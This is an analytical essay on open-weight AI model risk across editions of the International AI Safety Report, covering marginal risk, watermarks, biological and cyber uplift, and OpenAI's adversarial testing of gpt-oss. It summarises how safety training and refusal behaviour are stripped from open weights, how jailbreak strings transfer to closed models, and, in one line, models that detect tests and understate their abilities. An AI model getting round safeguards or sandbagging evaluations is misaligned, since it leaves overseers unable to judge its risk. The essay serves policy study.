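1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times its original level

That is an increase of 165%, and the risk has already doubled by the fifteenth release. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees a 5% increase every time, so if they accepted the first release, they have no reason to refuse the twentieth. Even without compounding, if each release added 5% of the original risk, the total would double after twenty releases.

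This happens because the baseline moves with each release. NTIA's third condition has such a baseline because it compares future open models with those already available. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* similarly criticizes a developer's release test as "based on a moving target" and made without outside oversight. Within weeks of that developer's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

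Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would show the growing total but not when to stop. The 2025 Report proposes that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on tolerable risk, then measure marginal risk against it. If the limit in the example were 1.5 times the original risk, the first eight releases would pass, bringing the total to about 1.48 times, and the ninth would fail because it would raise the total to about 1.55 times.

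A limit of this kind is harder to use than the example suggests. People turned to marginal risk partly because it requires only a comparison, which is easier than estimating the total risk of an attack. A fixed limit requires at least a rough estimate of that total, and governments with different priorities will choose different limits. The limit must also cover all developers together. If twenty companies each release one model, the ninth can fairly object that its model is no worse than the first, and withholding it achieves little if the tenth company releases its own.

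Improving defences can keep total risk from rising. The 2025 Report itself notes that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. If better defences cut the risk in the example by 3% after each release, it would be about 1.44 times the original level after twenty releases, just under the limit. If they cut it by 5% each time, the risk would end slightly below its original level.

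For open weights, defences matter more than this arithmetic implies. Nobody can recall published weights, so if they push the total risk over the limit, stronger defences are the main way to bring it back down. Because those defences take time to build, the limit has to leave some room for error.

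## January 2025: the first full report weighs benefits and risks

The Interim Report covered open models in part of one paragraph and declined to judge them overall. In his foreword to the 2025 Report, Bengio lists open-weight models among the topics the experts had added since then. The new section on these models (Section 2.4, starting on page 149) runs about eight pages and cites 32 works, compared with two in the earlier passage.

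Section 2.4, on open-weight models, closes the chapter on risks, after the sections on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. This placement fits the report's view that how a developer releases a model increases or reduces many of the other risks. The executive summary now has a paragraph on open weights, but the two-page list of key findings, which ministers are most likely to read, still does not mention them.

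The 2025 Report's chapter on risk management also repeats the Interim Report's paragraph almost word for word. It omits the sentence saying that the Interim Report had not assessed the overall impact of open models, but Section 2.4 does not assess that impact either. Section 2.4 describes every way of releasing a model as a trade-off and ends by telling policymakers that there is "no single correct answer" because governments and institutions have different priorities.

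The writing group had become more evenly mixed, which made agreement on a verdict unlikely. Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor, who led the two papers behind the Interim Report's passage, had not contributed to that report, but both joined the writing group for the 2025 Report, as did Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of Seger's paper. Rishi Bommasani stayed on, and another member was Stephen Casper of MIT, who had led a paper arguing that auditors cannot test a model rigorously if they can only send it questions. The list of contributors does not match people to sections, so readers cannot trace a sentence in Section 2.4 to one camp. The reviewers included Meta, Hugging Face, Anthropic, the Mozilla Foundation and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

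### Seven levels of access

The International AI Safety Report places models on a scale from fully closed to fully open, adapted from a paper led by Bommasani. Two levels of the scale involve an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Comparison with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo | A hedge fund's private trading algorithm |
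| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney | Google Docs |
| API access | Send it requests from their own programs | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Squarespace |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune it for their own needs | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Salesforce's development platform |
| Open-weight | Download it and run it themselves | Llama 3, Mixtral | Microsoft Word |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, within the licence | BLOOM | Unreal Engine |
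| Fully open | Use, study and change everything freely | GPT-NeoX | Firefox, Linux |

The comparison with Microsoft Word is only partly accurate. People who buy Word get a working program without its source code, much as people who download Llama 3 get a working model without its training data. But few customers could alter Word, while anyone with modest skills and hardware can fine-tune a small open-weight model.

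Misuse risk rises most between API fine-tuning and open weights, because copies then leave the developer's control. The steps further up the scale probably matter more for the benefits. If the 2025 Report is right that the full benefits require more than the weights, a developer who publishes only the weights loses much of the benefit while still taking on most of the risk.

Some of the risk also exists with closed models that users can fine-tune. In a study cited elsewhere in the 2025 Report, researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. OpenAI can inspect such training data and refuse the job, but Meta cannot do this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy of Llama.

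The scale describes ways of reaching a model, so one model can be on several levels at once. The table gives GPT-4o as an example of API fine-tuning, but most people used it through ChatGPT, which is hosted access. The report does not apply the scale consistently. The paragraph carried over from 2024 still calls ChatGPT "fully closed", a label that Section 2.4 reserves for models used only inside a company.

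A year later, *Beyond the Binary* also argued against sorting models into open and closed. It found significant differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions, so two models at the same level of openness may have been tested very differently before release.

### The benefits and the evidence for them

The first benefit is avoiding the cost of training. According to the 2025 Report, the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, and the most expensive model was likely to cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. Few companies, universities or states can pay that, but many can use weights that someone else has paid for. This is the only benefit for which Section 2.4 gives figures specific to AI. They show how much money a download saves, but not how many people have used such weights or what they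 gained.

The second benefit is that people can adapt a model to needs its developer ignored, such as those of minority-language speakers. According to another section of the 2025 Report, researchers in low- and middle-income countries rely on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. But most of these models come from countries with strong digital infrastructure and are less accurate in many non-Western languages, partly because their training data contained little text in those languages. Copyright and privacy restrictions also limit what researchers can do. In November 2024, a single top-end AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000. Even with open weights, these researchers still depend on foreign developers and scarce hardware.

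The third is outside scrutiny, since more people can examine an open-weight model than a closed one, and in more depth. In support, the report cites an article from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about the lessons of open source software. This is evidence by analogy, and Seger and colleagues had already objected that flaws are harder to fix in AI models than in software. Section 2.4 partly avoids their objection by claiming only that scrutiny helps developers correct flaws "in future releases", which could be true even if nobody repaired the copies already in use.

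The 2025 Report's section on risk assessment gives better support for scrutiny as a benefit of open weights. It finds that outside evaluators need more direct access to models than companies usually give them, and that companies have little incentive to give more. Evaluators can get this access to an open-weight model without asking the company. This helps them test closed frontier models only by letting them develop their methods on open ones.

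The fourth benefit is research and innovation more generally, which Section 2.4 asserts without measuring. The executive summary helps explain why, since it places the benefits of general-purpose AI outside the report's scope. Section 2.4 therefore compares risks that had been studied for a year with benefits that the report mostly leaves aside.

Later work lists much the same benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* groups them into transparency and oversight, research, wider adoption and innovation, and the spread of benefits and power beyond a few countries and companies. The 2025 report mentioned power only briefly, noting that open weights reduce reliance on a few large technology companies or, potentially, states. Spreading power may be the most important benefit for people who distrust those companies, but it is very hard to measure.

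### The risks and the evidence for them

The 2025 Report states plainly that safeguards are easier to remove from an open model than from a closed one, filling the most serious gap in the Interim Report's passage on open models. It cites experiments on chat versions of Llama 2. In two studies with several authors in common, researchers cheaply removed the safety training from the versions with 13 billion and 70 billion weights. Another study traced refusal to a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. Someone with the weights can suppress that pattern, and the model then largely stops refusing.

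These experiments make the removal of safeguards the best-supported claim about risk in Section 2.4. They do not show how much an attacker gained over someone using a closed model. In December 2024 it was still generally easy to find new "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, for the best closed systems. If attackers can get past a closed model's refusals by rewording a request, an open model without refusals gives them less of an advantage than it seems to. That advantage grows as the safeguards on closed models improve, which makes the experiments more worrying.

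Users can also add abilities that the developer deliberately left out. In an example from the report's section on biology, some developers of biological AI models kept dangerous viral sequences out of the training data, and other researchers later fine-tuned those models on such sequences. Their purposes were beneficial, but the case shows that leaving data out does not permanently limit what an open model can do. Biological models are often open-weight and need less computing power than large chatbots. Output filters for them are also hard to design, because the molecules a drug designer wants overlap heavily with the ones a filter should block.

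Releasing a model's weights can also create risks for companies that keep theirs private. The International AI Safety Report cites work in which researchers used the weights of open models to construct text strings that defeat safeguards, and found that the same strings also worked on closed models. A comparison of open and closed models can miss this harm, because the open release makes the closed models less safe too.

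Open release can also spread unintended flaws. If a model is biased, easy to attack or good at passing tests without behaving well afterwards, every product built on it may have the same problem. Products built on closed models may also inherit flaws, but the developer of a closed model can replace the faulty version for everyone.

The evidence of actual harm is uneven. Section 2.4 cites studies linking open image models to more sexual abuse imagery, but for biology it cites a 2023 study of chatbots that found no significant added risk. It leaves out newer tests, described elsewhere in the report, that led OpenAI to raise its own rating of biological risk for its best model, o1, from "low" to "medium". Because o1 was closed, these tests did not measure the effect of open release, but they did show that the 2023 result was out of date.

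*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. It argues that better safeguards would also protect the benefits of openness, because they could prevent a backlash against open models.

### Who gains in the market

In Section 2.4, the 2025 Report identifies a "key evidence gap" on whether open release weakens or strengthens the dominant AI companies. It presents arguments for both.

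In the short term, a small company can take a model with an open source licence and build a product that it could not otherwise afford. The International AI Safety Report supports this with a study for the European Commission, which estimated that about €1 billion invested in open source software in the EU in 2018 produced an economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion. The report suggests that open-weight AI "might" have a similar impact.

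There are good reasons to doubt that the figure carries over:

- The writers apply the comparison only to models under an open source licence, and many open-weight models have more restrictive ones.
- The estimate covers many kinds of software, much of which runs cheaply on ordinary computers. Large AI models need expensive chips whenever anyone uses them.
- It measures the total gain to the economy, which says nothing about who receives it. A country could become richer from open models while its AI market became more concentrated.

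The International AI Safety Report calls the democratisation of AI "apparent" and describes how publishing a model's weights can benefit the company that does it. The company's tools may become the industry standard, as the report says was happening with Llama. The company can then add other people's improvements to its own products for free and recruit engineers who already know its technology.

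The report tentatively concludes that open weights affect competition differently at different levels of the market. They are more likely to increase competition among companies that build applications, but it is unclear whether they would increase or reduce it among companies that train the underlying models. The effect will also depend on how openly the developer releases the model and how far apart the competitors are. An open model close to the best closed one could force rivals to cut prices, while a much weaker one would probably compete only for simple tasks.

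Section 2.4 leaves out a further level, cloud computing. The report's section on market concentration, which does not discuss open release, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67% of the world cloud market. A start-up that runs a free model on servers rented from one of these companies still depends on a large company, although it can move the model to another supplier.

Given this uncertainty, the claim near the end of Section 2.4 that open-weight models have "strong benefits in transparency, competition, and concentration" is too confident, even though it covers only "some parts" of the AI ecosystem.

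### Why a watermark requirement fails

A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI output that software can detect. In text, it is usually a slight preference for certain words. Detectors can recognise watermarks with near-perfect accuracy when nobody has tampered with the output, according to the 2025 Report, so a government might want to require them. The report calls a requirement for robust watermarks on open-weight models "currently infeasible" (Section 2.4).

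The company that runs a closed model can add the watermark pattern as the model chooses its words. Someone who downloads a model runs it with their own software and can skip that step. Developers can instead try to train the pattern into the weights, but users can then weaken it with more training. Section 2.4 cites no study for its conclusion, though later experiments support it.

The following month, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested the watermarks then available for open models. The watermarks survived quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, but did not survive all the changes that users commonly make.

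Designs have since improved. *OpenStamp* (2026) presents a new watermark of the same name and compares it with three older designs. Researchers fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens (words and parts of words). All the watermarks faded, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp further in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. After they rounded the weights or removed 30% of them, the detector still recognised 85.6% to 94.8% of the marked texts. After only 500 steps of fine-tuning, it recognised 28.8% for Llama-2-7B and 11.6% for another small model, Mistral-7B.

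*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports better results for a different watermark design, which still identified 60.4% and 65.5% of texts from two models after 1,000 training steps. Two older designs identified between 17% and 39%. The simulated attackers trained the models on ordinary text without knowing which parts carried the watermark, so a better-informed attacker might remove more of it. The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models and training.

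A detector that finds 60% of marked texts could help a researcher estimate how much online writing comes from a particular model, but it would not stop a determined person from hiding a text's origin. That person could also publish the altered model so that others could avoid the watermark without any effort.

The word "robust" is therefore important in the writers' conclusion, because developers can't make a watermark that nobody can remove, but they can make one that catches careless users. The 2025 Report compares watermarks to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can easily avoid leaving them. People can also remove watermarks from a closed model's output, often with simple edits.

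Even a perfect watermark would do little about fake sexual images, the best-documented harm from open release, because proving that an image is fake does not necessarily repair the victim's reputation or relationships.

### Mitigations and advice to policymakers

The technical remedies in Section 2.4 are mostly early research. One is to split a model in two, using "retrieval" models that look up information in a separate database. A developer could then publish the harmless part and restrict access to the dangerous part. The 2025 Report describes such models as rigid and dependent on access to the source data. It also mentions methods that make a model perform worse if someone tampers with its weights, but says these methods are immature and themselves reduce performance.

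Because no single method works well, the International AI Safety Report recommends precautions at every stage, from choosing the training data to telling users about flaws after release. It suggests that developers of closed models take them too, in case the weights leak. The advice is sensible, but Section 2.4 does not estimate how much the combined precautions would reduce misuse. Several weak precautions can stop an amateur but still fail against someone skilled enough to remove them one by one.

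Section 2.4 ends with six challenges for policymakers. Two are to measure the risk that openness adds more accurately and to keep updating those measurements, because more capable models may raise the risk while better defences lower it. Two more are warnings against rules that nobody can enforce, such as compulsory watermarks or limits on fine-tuning downloaded models. The other two are to consider the downsides of restrictions and to weigh added risks against added benefits.

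The warnings about enforcement are the most useful part of the list because they rule out some of the options governments might have after a release, which makes the decision before it more important. The report does not draw that conclusion, in keeping with its mandate not to recommend policies.

### The evidence dilemma when a decision is permanent

The 2025 Report's best-known idea about policy is the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can study it, so governments often have to decide before the evidence is available. Measures taken early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm. The 2025 Report gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

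The International AI Safety Report presents the dilemma in general terms and does not apply it to open weights in Section 2.4. The dilemma is sharper for open weights because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights already released. The section on biology comes closest to this point, warning that "there may be little that can be done" if someone discovers a dangerous capability in a tool already released.

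An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for five years if its developer published the weights. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden use that would do 60 units of harm a year. The developer can publish now, or test the model for a year and publish only if it finds nothing. If the tests always reveal the harmful use, the expected results are:

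Publish now: (5 × 10) − 0.1 × (5 × 60) = 20

Test first: 0.9 × (4 × 10) = 36

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting a year to run tests is better still. If the chance of a hidden harmful use is below about 4%, though, the benefits lost during that year outweigh the harm the tests would prevent. If the tests reveal nothing and the developer publishes anyway, waiting only delays the release, and the expected result falls to 16.

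Advocates of openness can fairly object that the example leaves out the permanent damage waiting can do. Researchers may miss a flaw in closed models that they would have found by studying the open one, and small companies may commit to a closed supplier. A competitor may also publish a similar model in the meantime, in which case the delay prevents little harm. The case for waiting is therefore stronger the further a model is ahead of those already available for download.

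The 2025 Report describes two ways companies and governments were trying to ease the dilemma. Some frameworks call for new safeguards when evidence of a risk appears, and others require evidence of safety before release. For open-weight models, the first kind helps only if the evidence arrives before the weights are published, perhaps from tests on a closed model of similar ability. Later evidence can still guide society's defences and the developer's next release, but the developer can't use it to restrict how people use copies they already have.

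In his note on developments after the report was written, Bengio cites DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that advanced reasoning was becoming cheaper, but he does not mention that DeepSeek had published the model's weights.

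## 2025: new evidence on biological and cyber misuse, and the First Key Update

The First Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, covers the growing capabilities of AI and their effect on several risks, including biological and cyber attacks. It does not discuss open-weight models, but it describes how three leading developers added safeguards to their newest closed models as a precaution. Developers cannot enforce most of those safeguards once people have downloaded a model. Ten weeks before the update, OpenAI had published two open-weight models, along with a study of how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one.

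### Open weights in the First Key Update

In the foreword, Bengio says the update focuses on areas that had changed significantly since January 2025. Neither the main text nor the list of definitions mentions open weights. The update cites the technical papers on two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for progress in processing long documents, and the paper on a third, DeepSeek's R1, for its training method. The gpt-oss paper also contains OpenAI's assessment of whether attackers could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, which was far more relevant to the update's chapter on risks.

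The Australian government's summary of the update lists three key findings, which cover capabilities, autonomy and models' ability to detect when they are being tested, but not open release.

The omission may have been planned, since Key Updates are short and the second, six weeks later, covered safeguards. But someone who read only the October update would have learned that the dangers were growing and that developers were responding, and would not have learned that the response depends on developers keeping the weights private.

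### What the biological tests measured

In January, the 2025 Report's section on open weights cited a 2023 study of chatbots that found no significant added biological risk. The First Key Update concludes that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but calls the evidence limited and contested. A summary box in the Update says less cautiously that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats. The evidence fits the more cautious wording better, because most of it comes from testing models and little from observing what people can do with them.

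In the most striking result, from virology, models did better than 94% of human specialists at identifying what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. The questions were hard even for the experts, who averaged 22%, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model.

OpenAI ran similar tests, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the human scores. In one test, 19 scientists with doctorates looked for errors in published laboratory protocols. Their median score was 42%, and none of the models reached it. Another test used multiple-choice questions about knowledge people usually gain only by doing the work or knowing the right colleagues. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts.

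By mid-2025, models did better than most specialists on some written tests and worse on others. These tests do not measure whether an attacker has the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attack would also require. The two uplift studies of early 2024 compared people with and without a model, but only on written tasks. The First Key Update describes no experiment that compared untrained people attempting laboratory work with and without a model.

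The First Key Update also discusses AI tools that design proteins, and "cloud laboratories" that run automated experiments for remote customers. It suggests that these may spread some of the knowledge and skills that have historically been barriers to making weapons. The 2025 Report had noted that specialised biological models are often open-weight. The update charts the growing number of biological AI tools but does not repeat this point.

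The First Key Update acknowledges that many of these studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, that the help models gave varied between stages of weapons development, and that researchers still disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

### Uplift shown and uplift not ruled out

Three developers acted before that disagreement was settled. The First Key Update describes their decisions:

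| Developer and model | What the developer concluded | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | It could not establish that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could not rule it out | "AI Safety Level 3": stronger security against theft of the weights, and restrictions to prevent weapons-related use |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | It had no definitive evidence that the models could help novices create biological weapons, but could not rule it out | "High capability" safeguards: tighter security and measures against misuse |
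| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model's technical knowledge was enough to count as an early warning sign | Additional measures when releasing the model |

On the day the update appeared, its chair and lead writers wrote in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), that the companies could neither definitively prove that their models posed risks nor rule it out.

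Evidence "shows" uplift when it excludes the possibility that the model made no difference, and "rules out" uplift when it excludes any difference large enough to matter. A wide range of results do neither.

An invented trial illustrates this. Novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, some with a model and some without. The organisers decided in advance that a 15-percentage-point rise in the success rate would be serious. The second-to-last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

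| People in each group | Success without model | Success with model | Difference in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 45% | +20 (−9 to +49) | Uplift neither shown nor ruled out |
| 200 | 25% | 45% | +20 (+11 to +29) | Uplift shown |
| 200 | 25% | 27% | +2 (−7 to +11) | Serious uplift ruled out |

For the first row, the margin on either side of the 20 points is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.29, or 29 points

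The first two trials found the same difference, but it was statistically significant only in the larger one. The first and third trials could both be accurately reported as finding "no significant uplift", although the first trial's results are compatible with a very large effect.

Anthropic and OpenAI were in a position like that of the first row, though they relied on several kinds of test and on judgement instead of a single trial. Their decisions are good evidence that the burden of proof had changed, because the companies no longer waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards. The decisions are only weak evidence that the models would have helped anyone build a weapon, but they do suggest some concern, since safeguards cost money and can frustrate legitimate customers.

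### Precaution when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model gives up fairly little by acting on a risk that nobody has ruled out, because it can relax the safeguards later if better evidence shows they were unnecessary. A developer who wants to publish the weights does not have this option, and protecting the weights against theft would be pointless.

If developers of open-weight models followed the standard that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to their closed models, they would have to withhold the weights, delay publication or make the model itself less dangerous whenever they could not rule out serious uplift. The First Key Update does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the findings unless open-weight models are far less capable or the closed models' safeguards have little effect.

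The First Key Update gives some support to the second exception, noting that users can get around many safeguards, for example by claiming to need the information for legitimate research.

Making the model itself less dangerous is difficult too. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut in biology data. The intervention was mild, so the result does not show that more thorough filtering would fail.

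The First Key Update also reports that, in laboratory studies, some models could detect when they were being tested, and some produced outputs that understated their abilities. This finding matters more for open weights than the update indicates, because underestimating a model's abilities could lead a developer to publish weights that it cannot recall.

### Cyberattacks and the balance with defence

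The Interim Report of May 2024 found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattack tasks. Seventeen months later, the First Key Update reported that AI systems were competing with top human teams in hacking contests. In a challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI identified 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted across 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%.

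Bengio and colleagues also report that, during 2025, leading models' first-attempt success rate at producing a working attack on a known, real-world software flaw rose from below 10% to almost 30%. In the same research, GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed "zero-days", or previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22.

The First Key Update made more cautious claims about complete attacks. Models still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a whole sequence of steps without human guidance, so the main near-term threat was people and AI working together. All these results describe 2025 models and are a poor guide to what later models can do.

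Evidence also came from real attacks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported that criminals and groups linked to states were using their models to translate technical material, analyse published flaws, write code for hacking tools and find ways to avoid detection. Europol, the EU's police agency, had reported a rise in malicious language models on the open and dark web, which made it easier for less skilled offenders to take part. Its report dates from 2024, so the trend had begun before the period the update covers.

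Most of this evidence concerns closed models, because AI companies can monitor only their own services. An attacker who switches to a downloaded model no longer appears in the companies' reports. The lack of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare. The update does not say whether the malicious models in Europol's report were built on open weights.

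The First Key Update says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Attackers may need only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice it. In some cases, defenders now have only days to fix a flaw after its disclosure, and the update predicts that this period will shrink further.

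They also cite a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. The Centre uses "almost certainly" for probabilities of at least 95%. The forecast covers what attackers will be able to do but not how much defences will improve, so the world could still be better defended by then.

Open weights help both defenders and attackers. A company can run a downloaded model on confidential code without sending the code to anyone, and an attacker can use one to study a newly disclosed flaw without leaving a record with a model provider. Organisations that are slow to install patches are probably most at risk, since a free model speeds up attacks on them whether or not they use AI for defence.

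### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's study is a detailed example of how to estimate marginal risk before publishing weights. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models, Wallace and colleagues retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result. Developers had usually measured how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests, but Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would change the model first.

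The study examined how capable the model was compared with those already available, and how much someone could improve it after release. It assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology and web searching, and another on 264 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

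For comparison, they chose three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's own o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

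The table shows the retrained gpt-oss's scores on OpenAI's four biology tests. The expert scores are OpenAI's benchmarks for strong human performance, which it calculated differently for each test.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gained through practice | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
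| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| Long written answers on biological risk | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |

The retrained model beat the expert score on the long written answers but scored below it on finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained versions scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

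The ranking against o3 depends slightly on the version. The researchers tested a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the release version for its model card and found o3 ahead on the first test in the table as well. The difference was 1.2 percentage points, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Gaps this small make little difference to how dangerous a model is.

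Retraining improved hacking ability much less. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early on promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

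### The case for release and its weak points

OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025 under a licence with few restrictions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. They describe their results as one contribution to the release decision.

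OpenAI applied two tests, an absolute limit on how capable the model could be and a relative limit on how far it could exceed existing open-weight models. The relative limit resembles NTIA's strict definition of marginal risk, but the study leaves out two of the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, since it contains little about existing defences or how easily society could strengthen them.

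The comparison with other open-weight models is imperfect. The researchers did not retrain the rival models and generally tested them without web access, so they probably overstated the risk gpt-oss would add. But they compared only test scores, which could understate that risk, because they acknowledge that a model may also be more dangerous if it is easier to run or retrain. If two models are equally capable, the one that more people can afford to run adds more risk. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80 GB data-centre chip, whereas Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

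The comparison with o3 is even weaker. It uses a version of o3 without refusals, which represents the public version fairly only if attackers can reliably bypass the public version's safeguards. If they can't, the comparison understates how much gpt-oss helps them.

Outside experts examined OpenAI's methods and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11. The experts were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent ones. The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with larger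 budgets than OpenAI had assumed, or about a company that retrained the model for legitimate biology and then published the new weights.

METR's most important criticism concerns the absolute limit above which a model counts as High. The closed model o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in published protocols, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not that o3 was safely below the limit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose view Mowshowitz reports, put the chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High at about 25%, though he thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

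### The moving baseline

The study also shows how quickly a baseline can change. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. When Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier because these newer models were so capable. If OpenAI had released the same model earlier, the same tests might have shown a larger advance.

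The 2025 Report's "boiling frog" objection, that many small steps can add up to a large risk, applies to this way of judging a release. Mowshowitz raises it about gpt-oss, which he describes as smaller, cheaper and more effective than its rivals, but not by enough to fail the test, and he adds that the "process can then repeat".

He also gives the main reply, which is that once someone else has published a dangerous model, publishing a comparable one adds little to the danger. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI will publish their next models whatever OpenAI does, OpenAI would prevent little harm by withholding its own.

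The reply is sound if a developer's choices do not affect other developers, but OpenAI's probably did. Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to train their own models on gpt-oss's outputs and to work out parts of OpenAI's methods from it. For that reason, he considered the release a huge mistake even apart from direct misuse. If he was right, gpt-oss also raised the baseline for later releases, an effect that comparing scores on the day of release does not measure.

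A better defence of OpenAI's decision is that it did not rely on the comparison alone. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels of capability without any single large step, and they therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. The High threshold is the kind of limit the 2025 Report had proposed, which lets a developer match its rivals only up to a set level of capability. But it restrains only OpenAI, and because the company has not published its criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold stays the same between releases.

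Baselines taken from closed models also change over time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. Under this rule, a model as capable as o3 would need less scrutiny each year as closed models improved, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The framework includes the caveat that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm a model could do later.

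## November 2025: the Second Key Update on the capability gap and safeguards

The First Key Update did not discuss releasing weights. Six weeks later, on 25 November 2025, the Second Key Update made open-weight models one of its six highlights. It says they are less than a year behind the best closed models and describes this as "shifting the risk landscape". It adds that greater openness can support transparency and innovation, but "makes it harder to control how models are modified and used". The press release, carried by PR Newswire, sounds more positive about access, describing the narrowing gap as "democratising access but complicating efforts to prevent malfunctions and misuse".

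The Second Key Update discusses open-weight models in three paragraphs of its main text. It lists benefits for research, access, transparency and reproducibility, and notes that closed developers often adopt techniques and safety practices that began with open models. However, people can use and change open-weight models without the developer's oversight, and many of those in circulation have been fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators had also become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

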